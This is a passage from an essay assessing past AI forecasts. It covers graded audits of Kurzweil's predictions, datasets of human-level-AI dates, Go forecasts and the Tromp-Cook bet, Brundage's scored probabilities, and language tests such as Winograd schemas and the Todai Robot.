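"Essentially correct" meant that Kurzweil expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. He defended this category by saying that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not just a few years early. That is a fair point about his general picture of the future, but it doesn't support his claim to be good at predicting dates. The same essay explains that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

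Volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions much more harshly. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine people to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, also graded them. In 2020 a different panel, with 34 assessors, graded 105 statements from the same book's predictions for 2019, and 24 of the assessors graded every statement.

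| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Panel of 34 | 2019 | 105 | About a quarter | About two-thirds |

The 2020 panel gave 3,078 grades, of which about 52% were "false" and 12% were "true". All the assessors agreed on only five statements, which were all about virtual reality and all marked false. The statement with the best average grade was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

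Those percentages are shares of grades, not of predictions. Luu, the programmer who graded futurists, averaged the grades for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". But averaging pulls results towards the middle, and by the same method only 32 statements, or 30%, came out as "false". The panel's view was somewhere between the two summaries, with a few clear hits, many clear misses, and a lot of statements on which sensible people disagreed.

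Some readers of the 2020 results suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, either he is always about ten years early, or events take about twice as long as he expects (a timing ratio of 2). Both explanations fit the 2009 predictions equally well, but a fixed ten-year delay would make most of the 2019 predictions true by 2029, while a ratio of 2 would make them true by 2039. Nobody has yet graded the book again to check.

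### How the grading moves the score

Counts of the statements in the book vary, and Kurzweil himself found 108 in January 2010 and 147 in October. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, 89 were rated entirely correct and 13 essentially correct in the January count.

Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can raise the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, then complained that the true one was trivial. The sentence scores 50% as two predictions but would be a miss as one. Splitting can also lower the score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, the author gets four misses for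 one mistake. This probably lowered Kurzweil's score in 2020, when a single wrong idea about virtual reality made a whole run of statements false. Because some statements depend on others, the 105 statements carry much less information than 105 independent predictions would.

Vague wording leaves even more room for interpretation. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct in his self-assessment, partly on the evidence of a travel jacket with pockets for gadgets. He had also written that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get near a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk and expected multicore processors to make up the rest. He marked displays that project images onto the eye as correct because a few existed. A grader who reads "commonly" as "in most people's wardrobes"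 will mark wrong many statements that Kurzweil marked correct.

Strict graders can also be unfair. The 1999 book predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and one critic called this "laughably wrong". IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012, thirteen years after the book instead of ten. That is 1.3 times as long as predicted, so the prediction was right if a 30% margin is allowed.

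Hindsight can make a correct forecast look too obvious to deserve credit. Now that smartphones are common, it is hard to recall how a forecast of small portable computers looked in 1999. Graders also have to remember when things became common. The 2020 panel worked in the spring of that year but was told to judge the world of 2019. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote, which was false in 2019 but became true a few months later because of a pandemic unrelated to his reasoning.

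The graders could also see that the predictions were Kurzweil's. Many of them were volunteers from the online forum LessWrong, where his reputation was well known. Armstrong and Sotala had recommended in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) that non-experts' predictions be judged without knowing who made them. Where that is impossible, they suggested asking whether a prediction would seem as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. A better audit would mix Kurzweil's predictions with those of other people writing in 1999 and remove all the names.

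That design would also supply a baseline, which these audits lack. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator" because he considered even 30% correct much better than chance. Readers asked what the chance rate was, and no one knew. A randomly chosen statement about what might happen would almost certainly be false, but an ordinary well-informed person in 1999 could have got a fair number of predictions right.

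### The claims in *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil's 2005 book does fall within the period. Its main argument is a hardware argument, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the steps with page references:

- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second (p. 113).
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second (p. 119).
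- The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing (pp. 119–120).
- One year's new computers will therefore perform 10¹² ÷ 10³ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all of humanity.
- By the mid-2040s each year's new computers will be a billion times more powerful than that (p. 120).

Kurzweil puts the "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, at about 2045. AI Impacts points out that he gives no reason for setting the threshold at a billion times the intelligence of all humanity. Machines that matched the intelligence of all humanity in the early 2030s would surely be disruptive too.

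Software is a more serious gap. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" (p. 126) and expected brain research to supply the rest, since the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year (p. 163). He did not show that this research would finish when the hardware was ready. The advances of the 2020s came mostly from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, with little help from brain scans. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected machines to match the range of human intelligence "within a quarter century" and to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. Both claims are still open. If they come true on time, he will have been right about the date and the importance of computing power, but largely wrong about where the software would come from.

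The claims that have come due are on a single page of chapter 6, which describes life in 2010. Several concern displays and virtual reality. These four depend on AI, at least in part:

| Claim for 2010 | Kurzweil's own grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time translation, "essentially subtitles on the world" | Correct | Capability: right, since a phone app could translate printed signs between English and Spanish by December 2010. Deployment: too soon, with everyday use in conversation only from the late 2010s (ratio about 2.8) |
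| Displays that overlay the real world with guidance and explanations | Correct | Right on phones, too soon on glasses |
| Virtual personalities that help with finding information, chores and transactions | Partially correct | Information: right, with Apple's Siri on phones in 2011 (ratio 1.2). General chores and transactions: too soon, about 2025 (ratio about 4) |
| Assistants that step in unasked when they see someone struggling to find something | Partially correct, graded with the row above | Too soon. Google Now offered some information unasked from 2012, but did not watch for people struggling (ratio at least 1.4) |

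This is a better record than the panels' grades for the 1999 book suggest, though four claims are very few. Kurzweil was roughly right about what a phone could be made to do in 2010, but he expected people to use these features every day much sooner than they did. A reader commenting in 2020 on *Assessing Kurzweil* made a similar observation about the 1999 book, that its predictions about software, such as speech recognition and the wide use of neural networks, had held up better than those about hardware and biology. This was an impression rather than a count, but it is odd given that Kurzweil reasoned from hardware.

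Some claims were correct only in a sense that was already true when they were made. In a talk in February 2005, Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010, which was false if taken literally. IEEE Spectrum observed that if he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some of computers' work, the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

### Collected dates for human-level AI

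Armstrong and Sotala studied many people's predictions rather than one author's. From a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, which was the range given in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. The paper concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. It also found little support for a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's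 expected death.

The conclusion about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found no column in the published data that divided experts from non-experts. The 2012 paper had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority. An expert who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and several people, including Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

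Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field, and the groups looked quite different:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So background does matter, although these figures cannot show which group is more accurate.

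AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and survey results from the same collection, leaving 65 predictions. People who volunteered a date in public tended to name one about a decade earlier than similar people who answered a survey.

Forecasts that human-level AI is "about twenty years" away have a bad reputation because people were already making them decades ago. The early failures are a reason to doubt the method behind such forecasts, but they don't settle how the later ones will turn out. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2026 and 2035, a period that is only now arriving.

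### Habits that went with accuracy

Luu's 2022 study compared forecasters to find out what the good ones did differently. Luu read each prediction strictly and judged that 4 of 59 Kurzweil predictions listed on Wikipedia were correct, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Among the better forecasters, the software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets.

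The poor forecasters tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject. They knew most of those subjects only superficially, expected computers or nanotechnology to solve almost any problem, and rarely studied their own mistakes. The better ones mostly knew a field in detail. They were also hard on themselves. Yegge, unlike Kurzweil, said that people had scored his predictions too generously.

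Luu's advice is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Luu had picked the better forecasters from memory and knew who had made each prediction. The tasks were also unequal, since Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead within his own industry and Caplan mainly bet against other people's rash claims. Someone can win nearly every bet against dramatic events without ever foreseeing one that happens.

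*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) took a milder view. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had asked the firm Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. These writers were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favour good forecasters. Most of their predictions looked at least thirty years ahead. When ambiguous cases and near misses were excluded, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Clarke got 58% right and Heinlein 6%, or 1 out of 17.

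Karnofsky concluded that past futurists were often overconfident but far from clueless, and called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine". He argued that if casual guesses by novelists come true almost half the time, careful forecasts about AI deserve some attention. Luu objected that every step of this argument is too generous to the forecasters. He said that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb had credited some statements that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could refute.

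Counting all ambiguous cases and near misses as failures lowers the scores to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein, still several times higher than Luu's score for Kurzweil. However, very few of the novelists' predictions named both a year and a measurable result, and a forecast without a deadline has many more chances to come true.

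## Games: bets, probabilities and performance curves

Predictions about games are much easier to judge, because games have rules and a winner. Go is the best case, since several people made public forecasts of the same event, a program's first victory over one of the world's best players.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in all three games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the year when programs reached the top human level. Using 2016 instead would not change any of the verdicts below.

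### Forecasts of a champion-level program

In October 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* that a champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years. Hsu had helped design Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he expected the same very fast search through an enormous number of possible continuations to work for Go. By his own account, all the leading Go programmers belittled this brute-force approach, and the best programs still lost to good amateurs. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 8.4 years after the prediction and Ke Jie 9.6 years after it, both within his deadline.

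David Levy, a chess master who had correctly predicted the year of Kasparov's defeat, was far too cautious about Go. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, written a month before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Levy admitted he had told anyone who would listen that computers wouldn't beat the best Go players until about 2035. One reason was the number of possible moves, 361 at the start of a game against 20 in chess. The other was that strong players often can't explain why a move is good. They say that a position has "better shape", which is too vague for a programmer to turn into code. Levy assumed that programmers would have to rely on experts' explanations, but AlphaGo learned from records of experts' games.

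Amateurs made forecasts too. Hsu's article set off a long argument on the technology site Slashdot, under prostoalex's *Cracking Go* (2007). One user, a former player called eklitzke, thought the game was so subtle that programs would not beat professionals for at least a decade, and would take longer to beat the very best players. Another user, asparagus, pointed to a new search method that already played well on a small board. Asparagus reasoned that the full board needed about 32 times the computing power, or five doublings, so programs might challenge the masters within ten years.

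By 2014 some specialists had become vaguer. In *Go-bot, go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that they believed programs would "eventually" match human grandmasters, but they gave no date. Google's *AlphaGo* (January 2016) reported that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years. It named no experts, and Google, which had just proved them wrong, had good reason to stress the surprise. But CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, which included a prediction from a developer of an earlier Go program, also put the expected wait at about ten years.

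| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, repeated until 2016 | Champion level around 2035 | Appeal to complexity | Too late (ratio 0.4 at most, counting from 2005) |
| Hsu, October 2007 | Champion level within ten years | Hardware argument, with chess as the reference class | Right |
| eklitzke, October 2007 | No wins over professionals for at least a decade | Appeal to complexity | Too late |
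| asparagus, October 2007 | Programs challenge the masters within a decade | Hardware argument, applied to a new search method | Right |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, July 2014 | Grandmaster level "eventually" | Steady improvement of existing programs | Unscorable |
| Unnamed experts, before January 2016 | At least ten more years | Not stated | Too late |

### Searching with random games

A traditional game program such as Deep Blue searches a tree of moves and replies, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. Both steps are hard in Go. A chess player typically has about 40 moves to choose from, while a Go player can have more than 250. Scoring is even harder. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the values of the pieces, but a Go stone is worth something only if the opponent can't eventually capture it, and finding that out may take many more moves of search.

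Monte Carlo tree search, developed in 2006, gets around the scoring problem. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain, the program takes a position, plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many times. If it wins 73% of the random games after one move and only 54% after another, the first move looks better. After each game, the program updates the record of every position on the path that led to the result, then adds a new position to its tree. It spends most of its time on promising moves but keeps trying neglected ones, in case a good move has done badly by chance. When time runs out, it usually plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins out of 100,000 are better evidence than 7 out of 10.

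The method also let programs benefit from faster computers. According to computer-go.info, a site on the history of computer Go, processor speeds had been doubling every two years, but this had done little for Go programs because the best ones used methods that scaled badly. Playing random games scales well, since twice as much computing gives twice as many games. In 2008 the French program MoGo, running on a supercomputer with 800 nodes, beat an 8-dan professional after a head start of nine stones. (Professional ranks run from 1-dan to 9-dan.) In August 2009 the Canadian program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, a 9-dan professional, in an even game on a small 9-by-9 board.

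asparagus had therefore picked the right method in 2007, but the arithmetic was too cautious. It implied that programs would need about ten years to play on the full board as well as they already played on the small one, at roughly the level of a strong amateur. The Japanese program Zen reached that level in 2009.

### What a straight line would have predicted

Handicap games against professionals give a rough measure of progress. MoGo needed nine stones in 2008 and won a game against Chou with seven in early 2009. American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) reports that Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, in March 2012. In July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues still cited a four-stone win by the program Crazy Stone as the best result on the full board. According to computer-go.info, Zen beat another 9-dan, Kobayashi Koichi, with three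 stones in March 2016.

A straight line through any two of these results gives a date when the handicap would reach zero:

| Results used | Stones gained per year | Even game expected |
|---|---|---|
| Nine stones in 2008, seven in 2009 | 2 | 2012 |
| Nine in 2008, four in 2012 | 1.25 | 2015 |
| Nine in 2008, still four in 2014 | 0.8 | Late 2018 |
| Four in 2012, three in 2016 | 0.25 | 2028 |

An extrapolation made at the start of 2010 would have given a date about four years too early, and one made in 2014 a date nearly three years too late. The best of these extrapolations used data up to 2012 and missed the Lee match by only about a year. Zen's ranks on KGS, a website where people play Go, give a similar slope. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen at 1-dan in 2009 and 5-dan in 2012, a gain of 1.3 ranks a year, and one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone.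 According to the post, there was "no principled reason" to expect Zen to stop improving. Progress then slowed sharply, and in 2014 the previous two years of data showed no gain in handicaps.

These lines are unreliable because each relies on two results, some of them single games, and a program's best result overstates its strength. At a contest later in 2009, no program beat Chou with a seven-stone handicap in the program's favor. The hardware also varied, from MoGo's supercomputer to the four PCs that Zen used in 2012. Takemiya and Kobayashi were past their best years, and Lee was probably at least a stone stronger. Allowing for one more stone would add about ten months to the line that ends in 2012 and four years to the one that ends in 2016.

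Extrapolating from Go programs' ranks before 2006 would not have worked. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Gelly, Wang and colleagues, in *MoGo*, put the strongest programs of 2006 at about 10 kyu, but computer-go.info puts those of 1997 at around 1 kyu. These figures would mean that programs got nine ranks worse in nine years. More likely, the early ranks were guesses, because programs seldom played in tournaments against people and so had no proper ratings.

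### Neural networks and the break in the curve

The next advance was a better way of choosing which moves to search. The idea was already around in 2007, when Go programmers discussed Hsu's plan on their mailing list. In *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, McIntyre (2007) mentioned work at Microsoft on predicting professionals' moves and wondered whether it could narrow a Monte Carlo search. McIntyre didn't predict when this would happen, but DeepMind did something close to it eight years later.

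In late 2014 researchers, some of them at DeepMind, trained neural networks on positions from human games and found that the networks could choose good moves without any search. AlphaGo combined two kinds of network with Monte Carlo search. One kind estimated how likely a strong player would be to choose each move, and the program used these estimates to choose which branches to search. DeepMind trained this kind on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The other kind estimated who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to judge positions by random games alone.

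AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Experts thought Lee Sedol might still win, according to the headline of Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*.

Other Go programs stayed close to the slower trend since 2012. Zen needed its three-stone handicap against Kobayashi eight days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee, and in June 2016 a 3-dan professional beat Crazy Stone in an even game. People who said that AlphaGo had arrived ten years early were right by the trend since 2012, but extending the trend from 2008 to 2012 gave about the right year.

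Whether the change was sudden also depends on the period considered. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recalls its author's earlier argument that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion in six months. It contrasts this with dates from Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, which show programs taking more than thirty years to get from the level of a human beginner to the top. Someone forecasting in 2014 would have needed to know that closing the remaining gap of a few stones would take a new method, and that a well-funded team was about to try one.

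### Hsu's date and Hsu's method

Hsu's forecast came with an unusually detailed plan, so readers can check his reasoning separately from his date. Programs can skip, or "prune", many branches of the tree without changing the result. With one standard trick, the program stops examining a move as soon as it is clearly worse than another, which cuts the effective number of choices at each turn to about its square root. With a further trick, the program checks whether a position would still be good if the player passed, which cuts the number to about the fourth root of the original. The fourth root of Go's 200 or so choices is about 3.8, while the square root of chess's 38 is about 6.2. With both tricks, a Go tree therefore need not grow faster than the tree Deep Blue searched.

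Hsu thought scoring each final position might still take up to a million steps of further search, even after reusing earlier results, so he wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Better chips would provide a factor of 100, running 480 of them together would provide another 100, and ten years of improvement in chip technology would provide the last 100. The machine would examine more than 100 trillion positions a second.

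AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without such a machine. It searched thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its match against Kasparov, and won because it chose and judged them much better. Hsu had overestimated the search that Go required by a factor of billions. His date also didn't follow from his plan. He had a "gut feeling" that a trillion positions a second would be enough, and the first two factors of 100 already gave two trillion, without the ten-year wait for the third. The ten years probably reflected a general sense of how long such a project takes.

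Some of Hsu's reasoning was sound. He remembered that chess programmers had spent decades trying to imitate human thinking and had done much better once they let computers calculate. The leading Go programmers were wrong to dismiss calculation in the same way, since AlphaGo still relied on search and used a great deal of computing power, both to play and to train its networks. Hsu was right that growing computing power would settle the matter within about a decade, but wrong about how programmers would use it. The comparison with chess also gave a reason for caution, because Hsu mentioned that the economist Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a program would reach champion level within ten years. It took forty, a timing ratio of 4.

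### Brundage's probabilities

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecast AlphaGo's progress by watching what DeepMind was working on. In January 2015 Brundage wrote on Twitter that the company would probably make big progress on Go in 2015 or 2016, because of the networks published a few weeks earlier. Before the match against Lee, Brundage gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning and estimated a 90% chance that the winner, whether AlphaGo or Lee, would win 4–1 or 5–0. Both forecasts were right, but the public post recording them dates from the middle of the match.

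Brundage also extrapolated scores on old Atari video games. Researchers train one learning method separately on each of about 50 games, and express each score on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional tester gets 100%. In May 2016 Brundage predicted that the best median score would reach around 190–250% by the end of the year, and in January 2017 judged this about right. But a year later, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage 2018) put the best 2016 result at about 150%, below the predicted range, with the same settings for every game, or 250% if researchers adjusted the settings for each one.

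In January 2017 Brundage published a longer list with explicit probabilities, eleven of which can be scored:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI | 95% | True |
| No person beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True |
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True (434%) |
| Atari learning from a twentieth of the data used by an earlier program | 70% | True |
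| Score above 120% on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | 70% | False |
| An impressive advance in carrying learning from one task to another | 70% | False |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True (434%) |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True |
| Scores above 120% on DeepMind's 3D maze tasks | 60% | True |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False |
| A neural network in one of the top three StarCraft programs | 60% | False (fourth) |

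Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22 and called it barely better than chance. That figure includes a twelfth forecast that Brundage had said should not count, and without it the score is 0.21. Seven of the remaining eleven forecasts came true, so giving each a 64% probability would have scored slightly worse, at 0.23. The calibration was better, as the probabilities implied about 7.8 successes, close to the actual seven.

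Brundage noticed that the forecasts made by extending a curve had done best. The three about median and mean Atari scores have an average Brier score of 0.12, against 0.25 for the other eight. But their success depended on computing power. The 434% median came from Ape-X, a system that used far more computing power than earlier programs. With resources like those of 2016, the best median was 223%. The Atari researcher Marc Bellemare, who helped with the scoring, thought that all three forecasts would have failed in a comparison with equal computing power. In that case their average score would be 0.45, and the score for the whole list 0.30. The forecasts count as right because they didn't mention computing power, but they were partly forecasts of how much of it DeepMind would use.

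All four failed predictions were too optimistic. Brundage blamed two of them, on speech recognition and *Montezuma's Revenge*, on trusting a few experts who were enthusiastic about AI. The game is difficult because a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score gets almost no feedback. In October 2018 OpenAI published a program that passed the 120% mark, after 1.8 years instead of the predicted one.

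One of Brundage's forecasts, still open at that review, gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional at StarCraft, a real-time war game, by the end of 2018. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals in private matches, each by five games to nil. The wins came less than three weeks before the deadline, but DeepMind didn't announce them until 24 January 2019, so someone checking the forecast on 1 January would have thought it had failed. AlphaStar had an advantage in those matches because it could see the whole visible map without moving a camera. A version that had to move the camera lost a live game on the day of the announcement.

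A 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever the outcome, but the outcome would decide a bet, and Brundage had turned this forecast into one. People making such a bet need to agree in its terms whether a private match counts.

### The Tromp and Cook bet

The best-known bet on computer Go began in 1997. Darren Cook, a programmer, had asked people in the field when a program would reach 1-dan, the level of a strong amateur. John Tromp, a computer scientist who played just below that level, suspected that the answers would be less optimistic if money were involved. He offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

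Tromp played the program Many Faces of Go in London in the last days of December 2010 and won 4–0. In January 2012 he lost a rematch against a different program, Zen, 3–1. The rematch is sometimes remembered as the bet itself, which would make Cook the winner, but Cook had already lost the bet when the deadline passed. His side of the bet was still a close estimate of when a program would beat Tromp. It was only about a year out after more than 14 years, a timing ratio of about 1.1.

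The terms set in 1997 needed a lot of negotiation by 2010. They allowed "any program on any hardware you can bring to the playing site", which could have meant a laptop or a room full of servers. According to computer-go.info, Tromp and Cook discussed a $5,000 limit, then agreed that the first two games would use a computer in the room and that later games could use a remote machine. The match was shortened from ten games to seven. Tromp had also improved from 1-kyu in 1997 to European 2-dan, so the program had to beat a stronger player.

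Betting makes people commit to their predictions. In January 2012, a player on a Go forum said that no computer would beat him for the next twenty years, because each further stone of improvement was getting harder. Someone in the thread, *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*, asked whether he was offering another bet. The player's reasoning fits the slow progress of the next four years but not AlphaGo.

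However, if both sides bet on what they believe, an even-money bet shows only that their probabilities were on opposite sides of 50%. Tromp could have been 55% sure or 99% sure. Bets are also rare, and people choose which ones to make. In 1968 Levy bet £500, more than half a year's salary, that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. He later won another bet covering five more years. Levy never bet on the 2035 forecast for Go, so his betting record would include his successes at chess but not his biggest mistake.

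## Language: tests that critics expected machines to fail

Unlike the people who bet on Go, who named a year, critics who doubted that machines would understand language usually proposed a test and argued that nothing could pass it without understanding. Their arguments set no date to check, but they implied that any machine that passed would have the kind of understanding the test required. Machines have now passed several of these tests, and people disagree about what that shows.

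### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the best-known of these tests, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010 and published it the next year. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern expanded on it in a 2012 paper, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. They wanted a test that was harder to pass by bluffing than Turing's, in which a program can get by with jokes and changes of subject.

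A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the different word changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who used such a pair in a 1972 thesis. Levesque's most famous example is about luggage:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. The tester picks one of the two sentences at random, and the program has to say what is too large or too small. Grammar doesn't help, because it is the same in both sentences. A rule such as "choose the nearer noun" gives the suitcase both times, so it is right only half the time. Word associations don't help much either, since trophies and suitcases can both be large or small. People get the answer because they know that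 an object has to be smaller than its container. Levesque and his co-authors thought a program would need to know that too, and would need many other everyday facts for the other items, such as how people feel about someone who paid for their education.

The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge tried to exclude sentences with giveaways. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". A program could solve it just by knowing that pills don't get pregnant. Good items were surprisingly hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection never reached 300 sentences.

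Guessing gives a score of 50%, and people score about 95%. Programs stayed near the bottom of that range until 2018, then covered most of it in a single year:

| Date | Score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 pronoun questions at the only contest |
| 2018 | 57.1% | 285 original sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 of the original sentences |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | Unpublished schemas in true-or-false form |
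| November 2019 | 90.1% | 273 of the original sentences |

The 2018 score comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). According to the organisers' report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, six programs entered the 2016 contest and none got past the first round. That round used pronoun questions, mostly taken from books and newspapers, that are easier to collect than true schemas. Most entrants had written into their programs the particular facts that the published examples required, and these programs did no better than chance on new examples. The 2019 programs started from language models, neural networks that learn by predicting missing words in huge amounts of text. Researchers then trained them further on pronoun problems.

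Some colleagues had warned of this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, told Davis in an email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no progress on understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a researcher on language software, told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his program scored 72.5% in May 2019.

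In their 2022 paper with Kocijan, Gary Marcus and Thomas Lukasiewicz, Davis and Morgenstern agree that programs have largely overcome the challenge. Levesque did not co-write the paper. They say it was a mistake to assume that a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to just because people use it. They also say that Hofstadter, Hovy and three other sceptics were right. Neither the organisers nor these sceptics had named a year, so their timing can't be scored.

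### The Todai Robot

Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot project in 2011 to build a robot, mostly software, that could win a place at the University of Tokyo ("Todai"). NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives two targets, a high score on the national entrance test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own exam in 2021.

In 2016 the program took a mock version of the national test for the fourth time. It scored 525 out of 950 (55%), up 14 points from the year before, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016). Tokyo required at least 80%. Human students had improved by more, so the program's standard score slipped slightly, to 57.1. Standard scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the program would be ahead of about three-quarters of the students if the scores followed a bell curve.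 *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016) reports that it did much better than before in physics and worse in mathematics.

Noriko Arai, the project's director, blamed the program's poor reading. According to the Japan Times (2016), she said AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The program could search a large store of textbooks, but this helped little when it had misread the question. In November 2016 the team dropped the goal of getting it into the University of Tokyo.

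The following April, Arai told the TED conference that the program had beaten 80% of students on an exam that included a 600-word essay. Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* (2017) reports that the result "alarmed" her. The program could barely read, and the students it outscored would soon have to compete with machines for work.

Both of the project's targets were too early, though the 2021 target may have been off by only a few years. Language models could write a good high-school history essay by 2023, and they became far better at mathematics over the next two years. In 2025, DeepSeek got a near-perfect score on the Putnam, whose questions are much harder than those in a university entrance exam. It seems reasonable to guess that a model could first have passed the Tokyo exam in 2024 or 2025, which would make the timing ratio 1.3 or 1.4.

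Arai's decision to stop also implied that the team would not succeed by its final deadline of March 2022. That was probably right, since even the best language models of early 2022 were weak at mathematics. Her explanation was a fair description of the software of 2016, but it gave no indication of how long the problem would last, and poor reading turned out to be one of the first weaknesses that language models overcame.

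### Marcus's video test

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, convinced 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed Turing's test. The chatbot relied heavily on evasion. In a conversation reproduced by Scientific American, a tester asks how many legs an ant has, and the program answers between two and four, then three. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI, told WKNO FM (2014) that Turing's test had become "a gullibility test".

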